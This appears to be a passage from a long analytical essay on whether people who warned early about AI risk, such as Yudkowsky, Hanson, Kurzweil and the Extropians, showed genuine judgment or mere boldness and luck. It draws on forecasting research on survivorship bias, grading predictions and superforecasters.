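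A more serious limit is that these forecasters may have had very little skill. Mitchell and Pearce studied interest-rate and exchange-rate forecasts by the same newspaper's panel, and found that most members could not beat a random walk, a model in which the best guess about tomorrow's rate is roughly today's rate. If hardly anyone can foresee interest rates, a correct extreme forecast of them must be mostly luck. The same may not be true in a subject that some people understand better than others.

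Denrell distinguishes tasks that need a well-defined skill, such as running 100 metres, from those like trading stocks, where results depend on much besides skill. He puts entrepreneurship in the second group, and forecasting the distant future of a technology surely belongs there too. But he goes too far when he says that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all". "Predicting the Next Big Thing", his paper with Christina Fang, says in its abstract only that such a prediction *may* indicate poor ability. Whether it does depends on the ratio of good judges to bold people among those who made it.

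Denrell chose the survey partly because he thought its forecasters had nothing to gain from bold predictions. But Mitchell and Pearce's results are consistent with independent forecasters making more radical predictions than forecasters at financial institutions, perhaps because independents benefit more from being noticed. If so, some forecasters were bold to promote their business rather than because they misunderstood the evidence, which is about as bad for a reader deciding whom to believe.

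The biggest difference between these economists and the early movers is whether there was an expert consensus to depart from. The consensus forecast of inflation combines the work of dozens of people who study inflation for a living, so someone who strays 20% from it disregards a lot of information. In 2010 there was no such consensus about advanced AI, as Karnofsky found when he looked for one. The early movers therefore disregarded much less information, so good judges had less reason to hold back.

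They also said more than "yes" or "no". The economists in the survey had to give a single number, and the toy forecasters above had to predict a hit or not. Suppose the careful forecaster receives a tip of 4. Her best single guess is a score of 1, far short of a hit. If asked for a probability, though, she will put the chance of a hit at about 12%, more than five times the usual rate. That may be enough to justify preparing for one.

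So Denrell and Fang's result applies much more strongly to some early movers than to others. In 2011 Hanson remarked that Yudkowsky might be right about AI, which a careful forecaster could easily have said. Yudkowsky later recalled, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, that he put the probability of doom at around 50% in those years. Overreaction to a weak signal could plausibly explain that estimate, but it is a much weaker explanation for Hanson's remark.

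### Judging people only after the dramatic event

Boldness is also hard to spot because people usually ask who was right only after something dramatic has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) notes that after the 2007–08 financial crisis, people credited the economists who had predicted it with superior predictive ability. It then uses a simulation to show the effect of judging forecasters only after such events.

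In the simulation, a perfect forecaster knows everything that can be known in advance about each outcome. An extremist has the same knowledge but adds 2.5 to every forecast, on a scale where most outcomes fall between −2 and 2. Over all 10,000 cases, the perfect forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. But when Lerch and his co-authors scored only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error was 1.16 and the perfect forecaster's was 1.35, so someone who looked only at those cases would think the extremist was the better forecaster.

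This also gives forecasters a bad incentive. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that if people check predictions only after an extreme event, a forecaster benefits from exaggerating the probability of one, because nobody checks the prediction if the event never happens.

The economist Nouriel Roubini, famous for foreseeing the 2008 financial crisis, went on to make some wrong forecasts. Joe Keohane lists several in a passage reprinted in Institutional Economics' *Roubini*. In October 2008 Roubini expected the government to have to close the markets for a week or two. In January 2009 he expected oil to stay below $40 all year, but it ended the year just under $80. Keohane picked misses to make a point, so they aren't a fair sample of Roubini's work. Still, a reader who bet on his oil forecast because he had been right about the crisis would have lost money.

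The arrival of AI is a dramatic event, and it is the reason people are rereading blog posts from 2008. Those who look best in hindsight will include both people who understood something and people who always expected upheaval. If enough people speculate, the boldest may even look best of all. *A normative theory of luck* describes a model in which firms compete for the best result. As the number of competitors grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be the firm whose results vary most, regardless of its average.

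Fame makes it harder to infer good judgment from a correct early call. Denrell and Chengwei Liu argued in 2012 that exceptional success can be an unreliable sign of ability in fields where success leads to more success, because it suggests that a small initial advantage has grown. A person whose early essays found an audience gets invitations and funding, and in time a book or an institute. This is evidence that the ideas spread, but the most famous early mover may not have the best judgment.

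Denrell, Liu and Maslach find that one success can change how strongly the next success indicates ability. In one of their examples, able people succeed at a first attempt 60% of the time and less able people 40% of the time. Success brings money and contacts, which raise the chances of succeeding again to 70% for the able and 59.5% for the less able. Failure uses up resources, which lowers the chances on the second attempt to 50% and 20%. If the two groups are equally common, someone who succeeds twice is able with probability 64%, and someone who fails and then succeeds is able with probability 63%. If the less able recover from failure only 5% of the time, the second probability rises to 87%, and failing first and then succeeding becomes stronger evidence of ability than succeeding twice.

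They found such effects in Canadian hockey. Among players who reached the National Hockey League, those who hadn't been picked for the junior league scored more points than those who had.

In 2005 a person who worried about AI had little money or standing and risked looking foolish, so sound work from that time is fairly impressive. But by 2026 the best-known of these people have staff, friends at the AI companies and readers who remember their successes. A good forecast from someone with those advantages is weaker evidence of personal judgment than the same forecast from an unknown person, and a bad one is stronger evidence of poor judgment. Denrell and colleagues show that under some conditions a person who succeeds and then fails is less likely to be able than a person who fails twice, because the first person failed despite the advantages that came with success.

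### Pioneers and the price of new ideas

Garfinkel applied this kind of reasoning to Yudkowsky in 2022, and the debate that followed among AI researchers is the best available on how much being first should count as evidence of good judgment. He argued that the first person to take seriously the theory that covid leaked from a laboratory, when others dismissed it, is not necessarily the most reliable judge now of whether it is true. His other example was the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. The physicist who developed it would not necessarily be the best person to ask whether it is correct, if he were still alive.

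Garfinkel also gave reasons to trust pioneers less than other people who have studied a question. Pioneers may be attached to a theory and want it to be true and important. They may have believed it before the evidence justified it, since being too confident is one way to be early. They have also had fewer chances to show that they can change their minds. Garfinkel counts Karnofsky's public change of mind about AI risk as evidence in favour of his future judgment, and people who believed in AI risk from the start have no equivalent.

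The comparisons are good but inexact. Events have already vindicated the people who said early on that AI would matter enormously, while nobody has settled whether covid came from a laboratory or whether there are many worlds. The early claim about AI catastrophe is also unsettled, so the comparison with the lab-leak theorist does hold there.

The reasons for suspicion are better. Yudkowsky's early record includes some strikingly overconfident predictions, although Garfinkel chose them because they were bad. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010 and thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. One would expect such predictions from a person who readily believes that upheaval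 is imminent, and that person would also have been early about AI.

Garfinkel thinks people should generally defer somewhat more to pioneers, other things being equal, if only because they have spent longer on the subject than anyone else. But he argued that other evidence can outweigh this, and that in Yudkowsky's case it did. He later conceded that his post had not done enough to show how the considerations balanced out.

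Garfinkel also separates a pioneer's accuracy from their influence. Yudkowsky persuaded many people to work on AI risk, and Garfinkel thinks his effect on the world has probably been very positive. But if Yudkowsky had never published his essays and his readers had got the same ideas some other way, his beliefs would be just as reliable as they are now. People can be grateful for his influence without treating it as evidence that his probabilities are right.

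Richard Ngo, a researcher in AI safety, thought that Garfinkel was judging Yudkowsky by the wrong standard. In his view, important new ideas are rare, and a very small number of people produce most of them. Working in a field that doesn't yet exist is nothing like forecasting next week's weather, and anyone who does it will get a lot wrong. Most people with cleaner records have them because they never made any big claims, and in many cases they couldn't have come up with the early insights themselves. The arguments for AI risk look obvious in hindsight, and few readers ask how many foolish things they would have said if they had been trying to invent them in 2001.

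Ngo agrees that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but he thinks some of the apparent overconfidence comes from how people report their views. Someone who has already adjusted their view toward everyone else's will sound more sensible than someone who reports what their own analysis implies, but will contribute less. If critics reward the adjusted views, many people will end up deferring to one another. When deciding what to do, Ngo would rather weigh whole worldviews against one another than average probabilities question by question.

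He is right that a clean record can be easy to keep, because someone who never makes an unusual prediction can't be wrong about one. Most of the 944 people who missed the importance of AI in the invented example at the start have no embarrassing forecasts from 1999. Comparing Yudkowsky's record with theirs shows very little about his judgment. The right comparison is with other people who made big claims about technology.

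Garfinkel replied that Ngo had shown Yudkowsky to be an unusually innovative thinker, which Garfinkel had never denied. Whether Yudkowsky's probabilities deserve unusual weight is a separate question. Garfinkel said that by 2022 people in the community no longer needed persuading to take AI risk seriously, but did need to know whether the chance that everyone dies soon is nearer 5% or 99%. This seems right, and it limits how far Ngo's defence supports relying on Yudkowsky's probabilities. Someone who has ten brilliant ideas, nine of them wrong, is valuable, and all ten are worth studying. But that record is a reason to put the chance that the next idea is true at about one in ten, even if the person says 90%.

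### Telling good judgment from boldness

More argument about the early call won't settle which reading is correct, since both predict it. Evidence of other kinds would help.

A full list of the dramatic claims each early mover accepted, true and false, would be the most useful evidence. Lerch and colleagues show that the distortion in their simulation disappears when cases are sorted by what the forecaster predicted rather than by what happened. For early movers, that means asking how often their dramatic predictions came true, not how many of today's dramatic facts they predicted. Suppose one person accepted 20 strange ideas about technology and another accepted three, and each was right only about AI. The second person is far more likely to have seen something specific about AI, even though both had the same success.

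The ideas they turned down matter just as much. A bold person readily accepts dramatic ideas, while an original thinker with good judgment rejects most of them. There is some evidence that the people who were early about AI risk were selective. MIRI, for instance, rejected its supporters' arguments that even an infinitesimal chance of success justified supporting it, although those arguments would have brought in money.

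The direction of a person's mistakes is also evidence. Someone making forecasts about an unfamiliar subject should sometimes expect too much and sometimes too little. Yudkowsky's forecasts about nanotechnology and his own team's AI were both far too early, but he also underestimated deep learning. That second mistake looks more like excessive confidence in one theory of how intelligence works than simple excitement about technology. A reader can correct for that fault by giving his theories less weight, without discounting his general warnings.

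Another test is calibration, the match between a person's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Someone who says 90% about many different things and is right nine times in ten has earned trust the next time they say 90%. Dramatic questions come up too rarely to measure this, so the evidence must come from ordinary ones. It would also help if early movers gave two probabilities of catastrophe, one from their own analysis and one after taking account of people who disagree. A much lower second number would mean that Ngo's explanation of their tone is correct, while two similar numbers would mean that they really are that sure.

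Until somebody collects this evidence, a reader should treat the people who made the early call as a mixture of all three types, and should expect their average estimate of the risk to be higher than the good judges' estimate. If the 20 good judges and 16 lucky guessers in the invented example put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and the 20 bold people put it at 80%, the average over all 56 people who were right about AI is 35%, three and a half times the good judges' estimate.

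## How much of the early movers' record is survivorship and selection?

Suppose fifty groups of enthusiasts, none with any special skill, each adopt a different speculative concern, and each concern has an independent 5% chance of proving right. The chance that all fifty are wrong is 0.95^50, or about 8%. So there is about a 92% chance that at least one group is vindicated, and on average two or three will be. A vindicated group will have old essays that look prescient. Most of the others will have disbanded, and hardly anybody will remember what they were worried about.

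Someone who meets only the people who turned out to be right may reason that people without skill had just a 5% chance of being right, so these people must have skill. In this example they have none. Hines (2009), in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, makes a similar point about his own profession, futurism. He writes that anyone who makes enough predictions will eventually get one right by chance, and will often then complain that nobody listened.

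Being right is still some evidence of skill. Suppose five of the fifty groups are skilled and each has a 30% chance of being right, while each of the other 45 has a 5% chance. On average, 1.5 skilled groups and 2.25 unskilled ones will be right, so a group that was right has a 40% chance of being skilled, up from a starting estimate of 10%. But a reader needs to know about the failures to choose that starting estimate. If dozens of similar groups existed and nearly all of them were wrong, skill is probably rare among such groups, and the estimate should be low. A reader who has never heard of the failures will set it too high.

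By the same arithmetic, a single group with no skill that takes up ten such concerns has a 40% chance of getting at least one right. Some of the early movers' other concerns are on record, because several of these people were on the same mailing list in the 1990s.

### The Extropians

The Observer (1995) described the Extropians as a loose association of computer programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers and libertarians. They took their name from "extropy", meaning the opposite of entropy, and wanted to go beyond biological limits and move out to the stars. Max More, a 30-year-old from Bristol, was the main force behind the group.

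Maxwell Tabarrok read through the extropians' mailing list archive for *a double feature on the extropians* (2023). He names Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson among the prominent members, along with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of nanotechnology. Tabarrok was repeatedly surprised by how much of the modern argument about AI and existential risk its members had already discussed in 1996.

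But AI was one interest among many. *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, an article in Turing Church by longtime member Giulio Prisco, mentions cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), life extension, space colonisation, nanotechnology, AI, mind uploading and cryptography. Two of the seven, AI and cryptography, have clearly succeeded. Cryptography led to digital money. Hal Finney, a frequent participant, received the first Bitcoin transaction, and two other members had proposed similar currencies. Finney has been in cryonic storage since August 2014, and nobody has uploaded a mind, settled another planet or stopped ageing.

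Whether two out of seven is impressive depends on how likely each idea was to prove right by chance. If each had an independent 5% chance, a group without skill would get two or more right about 4% of the time. With a 20% chance each, that rises to 42%. Nobody knows the right figure, and the list of seven comes from an article about Bitcoin, which was bound to mention cryptography.

Prisco doesn't regard the other ideas as failures, because he is convinced they will have a huge impact "when their time comes". He may be right, but if every idea that hasn't succeeded is counted as pending, the group's record can never get worse.

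A forecast with a date is harder to defend once it fails. In 1995 Drexler and six other Extropians gave their best estimates of when certain advances would arrive, including indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that consume asteroids. Tabarrok later graded the estimates, and Drexler ranked last. He had expected that by 2026 people would have full molecular assemblers, machines that build objects atom by atom. He also expected that they would be reviving cryonics patients and uploading minds, and that a substantial part of the economy would have left the Earth. With 2026 nearly over, none of this has happened.

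One defence of Drexler is that if everything he predicted happens in the next thirty years, his timing was off only by a factor of two. He also correctly predicted in 1986 that a global hypertext system would be available within a decade. But a factor of two matters a great deal to someone choosing what to work on, and the defence assumes that the remaining predictions will come true.

In *Major Technologies*, a January 1999 message to the list, Yudkowsky thought the most likely killers were grey goo (nanomachines that copy themselves out of control) and a nuclear war provoked by nanotechnology. He wanted researchers at the nanotechnology company Zyvex to work in threes and take the best available truth tests. He expected it all to be over, one way or another, by 2025, with 2005 as the earliest date and 2040 as the latest.

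The predicted date was nearly right if AI began to transform the world around 2025, which is a fair guess. But the message described nanotechnology as the danger and AI as the rescue, so the prediction counts as a miss if it is scored on the story instead of the date.

Some members of the list were more careful. *The Problem with Futurism* (Hanson, 1998) quotes a message in which More complained that a reporter had misrepresented him. He had only said that he was unwilling to predict when a breakthrough in life extension would come, because it depended on other breakthroughs that nobody could time. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), Hanson asked the list whether its members overestimated technical change. He suspected that they pictured the particular process behind an innovation when they should have checked how long similar innovations had taken. This counts in favour of Hanson's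 judgment regardless of how AI turned out.

Finney recalled that the list at first kept its archives semi-secret, and that much of the early discussion is lost. The surviving record is therefore only a sample of early movers' hits and misses, and their admirers have had more reason to look for the hits.

### Grading people who weren't chosen for being right

The economist Tyler Cowen asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, and warned against selecting those who are famous for having got big things right. Karnofsky wanted people who had thought about technology but were famous for something else, so in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) he chose the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. The research firm Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and scored those with a horizon of at least thirty years.

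The percentages below are the share of predictions that came true, excluding those the scorers found ambiguous. The column on economic and cultural effects was calculated by subtraction from Karnofsky's totals.

| | All predictions | What technology could do | Its economic and cultural effects | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 44% of 52 | 73% | 32% | 48% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 47% of 277 | 51% | 40% | 58% |
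| Robert Heinlein | 32% of 60 | 41% | 19% | 6% |

Karnofsky thinks these writers' forecasting record is fine overall, mediocre but not hopeless. Asimov impressed him, for instance by predicting in 1964 that by 2014 people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones, but Heinlein did not. He thinks a forecast about AI that was merely as good as theirs would be worth taking seriously.

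If these rates are anywhere near typical, the 5% in the example of the fifty groups is too low for speculative thinkers. A higher rate strengthens the case for listening to them, but it makes any one success less remarkable. If a thoughtful amateur gets a third or a half of such predictions right, being right about AI is no great feat unless that prediction was much harder than average. It probably was harder than average, though Asimov's and Heinlein's records also differ most on the difficult predictions.

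Karnofsky's way of choosing the three writers may not have removed survivorship bias entirely. One reader of his post pointed out that writers whose imagined futures soon looked silly would have struggled to become classics. Another noted that Asimov was also a well-known futurologist. A third thought the comparison didn't help much because the AI forecasts Karnofsky had in mind, such as an explosion in productivity this century, were so much wilder than Asimov's.

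All three writers were right more often about what technology could do than about what it would do to the economy and culture, with combined rates of 51% and 35%. *Futurism's Track Record*, a blog post based on many old predictions, similarly found futurists far more accurate than elite opinion about which technologies were feasible, but too optimistic about dates and poor at foreseeing long-term social consequences. A commenter gave the example of the airship, which people foresaw long before anyone could build a useful one, and then wrongly expected to capture cities and sink navies. The claim that powerful AI is possible is mostly about feasibility, whereas the claim that AI will kill everyone depends partly on what people and institutions will do with it.

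Professional futurists did about as well as the novelists. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the most respected works in the field, and later judges found about 45% of its forecasts accurate. Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser read the two as 90–95% sure of their forecasts and concluded that they had been grossly overconfident, though he found it somewhat hard to imagine that they were really that sure. Karnofsky observes that a person can make interesting predictions that often come true and still be far too sure of each one, a distinction that applies to many of the early movers.

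### Why Kurzweil scores anything from 7% to 94%

More people have graded Ray Kurzweil than any of the other early movers, and their results hardly look like descriptions of the same man.

| Grader | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself | 108 | 94% correct |
| Kurzweil himself | 147 | 86% correct |
| Nine volunteers | 172, about 2009 | 42% true or weakly true, 46% false or weakly false |
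| A second volunteer group | The same 172 | 30% true or weakly true, 57% false or weakly false |
| A sceptical blogger | A Wikipedia list | 7% correct |

Stuart Armstrong organised the volunteers and reported the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He had first checked ten of the predictions himself, chosen at random, and found five true to some extent and four false. In a 2020 follow-up on Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019, 52% were flatly false, and false or weakly false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

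Some of the spread in the grades arose because the graders used different lists of predictions. But Armstrong's two groups graded the same 172 predictions and still differed by 12 points. Many of the predictions were vague enough that a charitable grader could find some sense in which they came true, and Kurzweil was the most charitable grader of his own predictions.

A forecaster's score also depends on what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteers scored that as two predictions, one false and one true, and one volunteer felt that the true one was trivial. A forecaster can also raise his score by predicting the same trend many times. If he predicts that computers will keep getting faster and they do, he may get one success or thirty, depending on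 how often he mentioned it.

Graders also disagree about lateness. Kurzweil's admirers count a prediction that came true a year or two late as essentially correct. Others think that when everybody expects a technology to arrive eventually, the date is the only impressive part of the forecast. Graders also sometimes misjudge current technology, because they haven't heard of a product or think a rare one is common.

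Heinlein's predictions raised a similar problem. In 1949 he wrote that interplanetary travel was "waiting at your front door". Arb's scorers took this as a forecast of cheap commercial flights and marked it wrong, but a reader argued that Heinlein meant only that the technology would be ready for anyone willing to pay. The same reader got another Heinlein prediction, about a central electronic brain controlling all aircraft, downgraded from correct to ambiguous.

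Even if assessors agreed on the scores, they would still need a baseline to compare them with. Armstrong thought 30% was far better than chance for predictions as specific as Kurzweil's, but admitted that this was only an impression. There is no natural way to say how likely a prediction such as "most computers will have no moving parts" is to come true by chance.

Kurzweil expected exponential growth nearly everywhere, and AI is one of the subjects where that rule worked, so judging him on AI alone makes the rule look more reliable than it was. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year and would be adding more than a year within ten years. The blogger who gave him 7% points out that the real figure for the United States was about 0.2 years, and that Kurzweil later moved the date to 2029. A reader of Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil's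 forecasts about software had done much better than those about hardware and biology.

### Twenty years away, since 1950

Predicted dates for human-level AI also have a survivorship problem. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Experts made 62 of these, and journalists, writers and other non-experts made 33. About a third of the predictions in each group put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and they followed the same pattern.

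They also tested the popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The joke is unfair, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

People have habitually predicted that human-level AI is about twenty years away. That meant around 1980 for someone writing in 1960, around 1995 for someone writing in 1975, and between 2021 and 2030 for someone writing in 2005. The person who made this prediction in 2005 looks far wiser today than the one who made it in 1960, though both may have reasoned in exactly the same way. The early movers of the 2000s were writing at a time when the usual guess fell in the right decade.

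### How often do early warnings prove right?

It would help to know what fraction of serious early warnings come true. Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy's book *Warnings* (2017) discusses Yudkowsky's warning about AI, but its past cases can't be used to estimate that fraction because they are all disasters that happened. For each one, including Hurricane Katrina and Bernard Madoff's fraud, Clarke and Eddy found an expert who had seen it coming and whom the authorities ignored. They then used what these experts had in common to assess people who are giving warnings now.

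In *Warnings*, Clarke and Eddy began with disasters that happened, so every expert whose warning they describe in the historical half of the book was right. There may have been just as many lonely, well-informed and stubborn experts who warned of disasters that never came. Without counting them, we can't tell whether people with those traits are more likely to be right.

A 2013 European Environment Agency review examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and accepted only four as genuine false alarms. In most of the rest, the risk was real, the question was still open, or nobody had imposed any regulation. This is evidence against dismissing a warning on the grounds that experts are always crying wolf.

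But four out of 88 is the share of alleged false alarms that were confirmed as false, in a list of cases notable enough for someone to complain about. It doesn't measure how often warnings fail. Warnings about chemicals and diseases also tend to start from some observed harm, such as sick workers or dead birds, whereas in 2005 nobody could point to a victim of misaligned AI. So there is no usable base rate for warnings like Yudkowsky's, and anyone who quotes one has probably taken it from a different kind of warning.

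### When a community agrees

Many thoughtful people in effective altruism and the rationalist community now take AI risk seriously. How much their agreement counts as evidence depends on how they came to agree.

Suppose 1,000 people read an essay about AI risk, and the 50 who find it convincing start a group. Everyone in the group agrees, but they would also all agree if the essay had convinced 950 readers, because only convinced readers join. The share of readers who were persuaded would be informative, but those who weren't persuaded seldom leave a record.

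Shared reading reduces the value of agreement further. If n people are equally good at estimating something, and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, then the average of their estimates is worth as much as this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the judgments of 100 people are uncorrelated, they count as 100 independent judgments. With a correlation of 0.1 between each pair, they count as about nine, and with a correlation of 0.5, about two. Nobody has measured the correlation among people who worry about AI, but many of them learned the subject from the same few writers. Even Yudkowsky and Bostrom belonged to the same mailing list in the 1990s, so they can't count as two separate discoverers.

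Yudkowsky's 2022 post "Death with Dignity" expressed the view that everyone was virtually certain to die soon. Garfinkel noticed that the post had a big effect on the community even though it made almost no new arguments. He concluded that readers were responding to what Yudkowsky believed as well as to his reasons, and he saw this as a sign of how much people rely on Yudkowsky personally. Counting those readers as independent support for Yudkowsky's view would therefore count his judgment more than once.

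However, the overlap is easy to exaggerate. Garfinkel himself had encountered Bayesian reasoning, research on cognitive biases and many other ideas popular with rationalists in college classes and books before he came across the community. Hanson spent years in the same circles as Yudkowsky without adopting his view of how AI would arrive.

Richard Ngo instead saw the community's agreement as evidence of Yudkowsky's good judgment. Effective altruists had moved strongly in Yudkowsky's direction over a decade, and Ngo found this much more compelling than anything on Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's mistakes. He also cited Paul Christiano's post listing his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. Ngo expected many other alignment researchers to accept the points of agreement, and he considered that significant evidence in favor of Yudkowsky's record.

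Ngo is right that a change of mind is better evidence than agreement. A person who starts out unconvinced, has something to lose, and changes their mind after studying the arguments has in a sense tested them. Karnofsky is the best example. Christiano's list is also good evidence, since he rejects several of Yudkowsky's claims and so evidently doesn't accept the others out of loyalty.

But a community's views can shift without any member changing their mind. If 20 of its 100 members worry about AI, and over ten years 60 unworried members leave and 60 worried newcomers replace them, the worried share rises from 20% to 80%. Effective altruism grew a lot over the period Ngo describes, and its growing interest in AI must have attracted people who already cared about it. To support his argument, Ngo would need to count both the converts and the people who looked into AI risk and came away unimpressed.

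It also matters how far the converts moved. In the same discussion, Ngo put his own credence in Yudkowsky's overall picture at perhaps 15 or 20%. If someone so impressed by the community's shift is no more confident than that, the shift supports taking the worry seriously but gives little support to near-certainty of doom.

### Critics choose their examples too

Garfinkel's case against Yudkowsky was a list of Yudkowsky's past mistakes, and a list of mistakes can be cherry-picked as easily as a list of successes. Garfinkel said from the start that his examples were cherry-picked, but he later decided that he should also have explained how he found them.

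A few years before writing the post, he had read old white papers, blog posts and mailing-list discussions to learn the community's history. His impression was that a dramatic and confident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage, and that the older beliefs had turned out to be wrong. Yet he kept hearing that Yudkowsky had an exceptionally good record. "Death with Dignity" finally prompted him to publish.

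He wrote down the examples that came to mind first. He had meant to present them as the main predictions behind each stage of Yudkowsky's career, then realised that he couldn't defend this. He thought he might well have wanted to add some more flattering examples. He didn't want to spend the time on a full accounting, so he dropped the claim that the list was representative and added warnings. After reading the comments, he was no longer sure that one of the examples belonged there.

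This unusually candid account lowers the value of the list. Vivid examples, such as a failed prediction of the end of the world, come to mind first. The list shows that Yudkowsky has made some serious errors, but it can't show how often he makes them. Garfinkel accepts that someone might be able to compile a similar list for any public intellectual.

He does have a decent reply to those who compare the early errors to a silly school essay. Very few people in their late teens or early twenties decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then found an organisation and work for years to prevent it. The prediction is also strikingly similar to the one Yudkowsky makes now, and even a single example can be informative if it is that close to the question.

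The blogger who gave Kurzweil 7% had a related problem. He took his futurists from Wikipedia's list, which was a fair way to avoid picking favourites, and all of them did badly. He then picked some good forecasters from memory to see what they did differently. He concluded that deep knowledge of a subject and a habit of learning from past errors lead to accurate predictions. That may well be true, but he remembered these forecasters for having been right, and he says this could bias the comparison. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions.

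People who dismissed AI have faced less scrutiny than either side in this dispute, since few researchers have gone back to grade them. A commenter on Karnofsky's post proposed looking up, for each old forecast, what sceptics said at the time and whether they had engaged with the argument or merely found it silly. That standard would credit a sceptic who was right about Drexler's assemblers for a good reason, but not one who had laughed at assemblers, cryonics and AI alike.

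Researchers could test the early movers more fairly using existing records. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* describes a searchable archive of about 256,000 messages over twenty years. Researchers could draw messages from it at random, extract every checkable claim, and have people grade the claims without seeing who made them. Armstrong and Sotala recommend judging non-experts' predictions blind, or at least asking whether a forecast would be as convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury. Random sampling would keep admirers and critics from choosing the examples, though graders would still argue over what Yudkowsky or Drexler had meant, as they did over Kurzweil.

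## Does good judgment on one question carry over to others?

Even if researchers graded the whole Extropian archive and found a few members who were reliably good at predicting technology, those members might not be good at estimating the chance of a catastrophe or choosing between AI laws. Step 4 of the argument depends on the assumption that good judgment carries over from one question to another. Psychologists have tested that assumption in other fields for decades, and since 2022 forecasters have made enough predictions about AI to test it there too.

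### Where experience improves judgment

Daniel Kahneman studied the mistakes people make when they trust their intuition, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuition was excellent. They wrote a paper together expecting to disagree, but found that they mostly agreed.

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concluded that people develop skilled intuition only when their environment contains reliable cues about what will happen and they have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock traders lack reliable cues, since any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed it.

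People can't tell from how confident they feel whether their judgment is reliable. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Feedback from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure.

Kahneman and Klein also think that most expertise is "fractionated", meaning that professionals are good at some parts of their job and poor at others. Auditors may be expert at checking accounts receivable but much weaker at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. If skill at predicting rain doesn't always carry over to hail, good judgment in noticing a technology may well not carry over to regulating it.

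The open questions about AI differ a great deal on both conditions.

| Later question | Reliable cues | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| What AI will be able to do next year | Many measures follow steady trends | Within months |
| How much AI companies will earn | Trends exist but are unstable | Within a year |
| Whether a safety method will work on far more capable models | Today's models, which may differ in important ways | None until such models exist |
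| Whether a law or treaty would reduce the risk | A few loose historical parallels | Slow, and nobody sees what would have happened without it |
| How likely an AI catastrophe is | No past cases | None, or too late |

Someone who has thought about AI catastrophe since 2005 therefore has twenty years of study but no practice, in this sense, at estimating its probability. They may still have good arguments, since Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply only to intuition. Engineers, for example, can calculate a great deal about a machine that nobody has built. But the early movers' published arguments don't produce a probability by themselves, so their estimates rest partly on intuition and the conditions apply to them.

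### How well past accuracy predicts future accuracy

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting political and economic forecasts from 284 experts and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Kahneman and Klein conclude from it that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasting, probably because the task is impossible.

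Tetlock also found that his experts were about as accurate outside their speciality as inside it. The better forecasters differed from the worse ones mainly in how they thought. "Foxes", who combined many small ideas and doubted themselves, were more accurate overall than "hedgehogs", who explained nearly everything with one big idea. This mildly supports step 4, since people can apply the same style of thinking to different subjects, but the support is weaker for early movers who think like hedgehogs.

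Much better evidence of a general skill came from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with Barbara Mellers and others. From 2011 to 2015, thousands of volunteers competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The organisers named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner put the correlation between people's accuracy in one year and the next at about 0.65, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. About 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% the following year. Forecasting skill evidently lasts, although some of that persistence came from the organisers putting superforecasters in teams together.

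*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) quotes the Good Judgment Project's finding that superforecasters stayed accurate "across hundreds of questions and a wide array of topics". The topics included elections, epidemics and exchange rates, but nearly all the questions were about world affairs and had answers within a year or so.

A correlation of 0.65 describes a whole year of forecasts, whereas an early call about AI is one forecast. Psychologists have a formula, named after Spearman and Brown, for how a test's reliability depends on its length:

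r_n = n × r_1 ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r_1)

Here r_1 is the correlation between people's scores on one question and their scores on another, and r_n is the correlation between their scores on two sets of n questions. If a year has 100 questions and r_n is 0.65, then r_1 is only about 0.02, and a score on one question correlates at about 0.11 with the next year's total. A forecaster who finished two standard deviations above average over a year (roughly the top 2%) should finish about 1.3 standard deviations above average the next year, but one who did equally well on a single question should finish only about 0.2 above.

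This is too harsh on the people who were early, because judging the importance of AI was harder and more revealing than predicting whether a currency would fall by June. But that one judgment would have to be as informative as dozens of ordinary tournament questions to provide as much evidence about a person's judgment as a year of tournament results.

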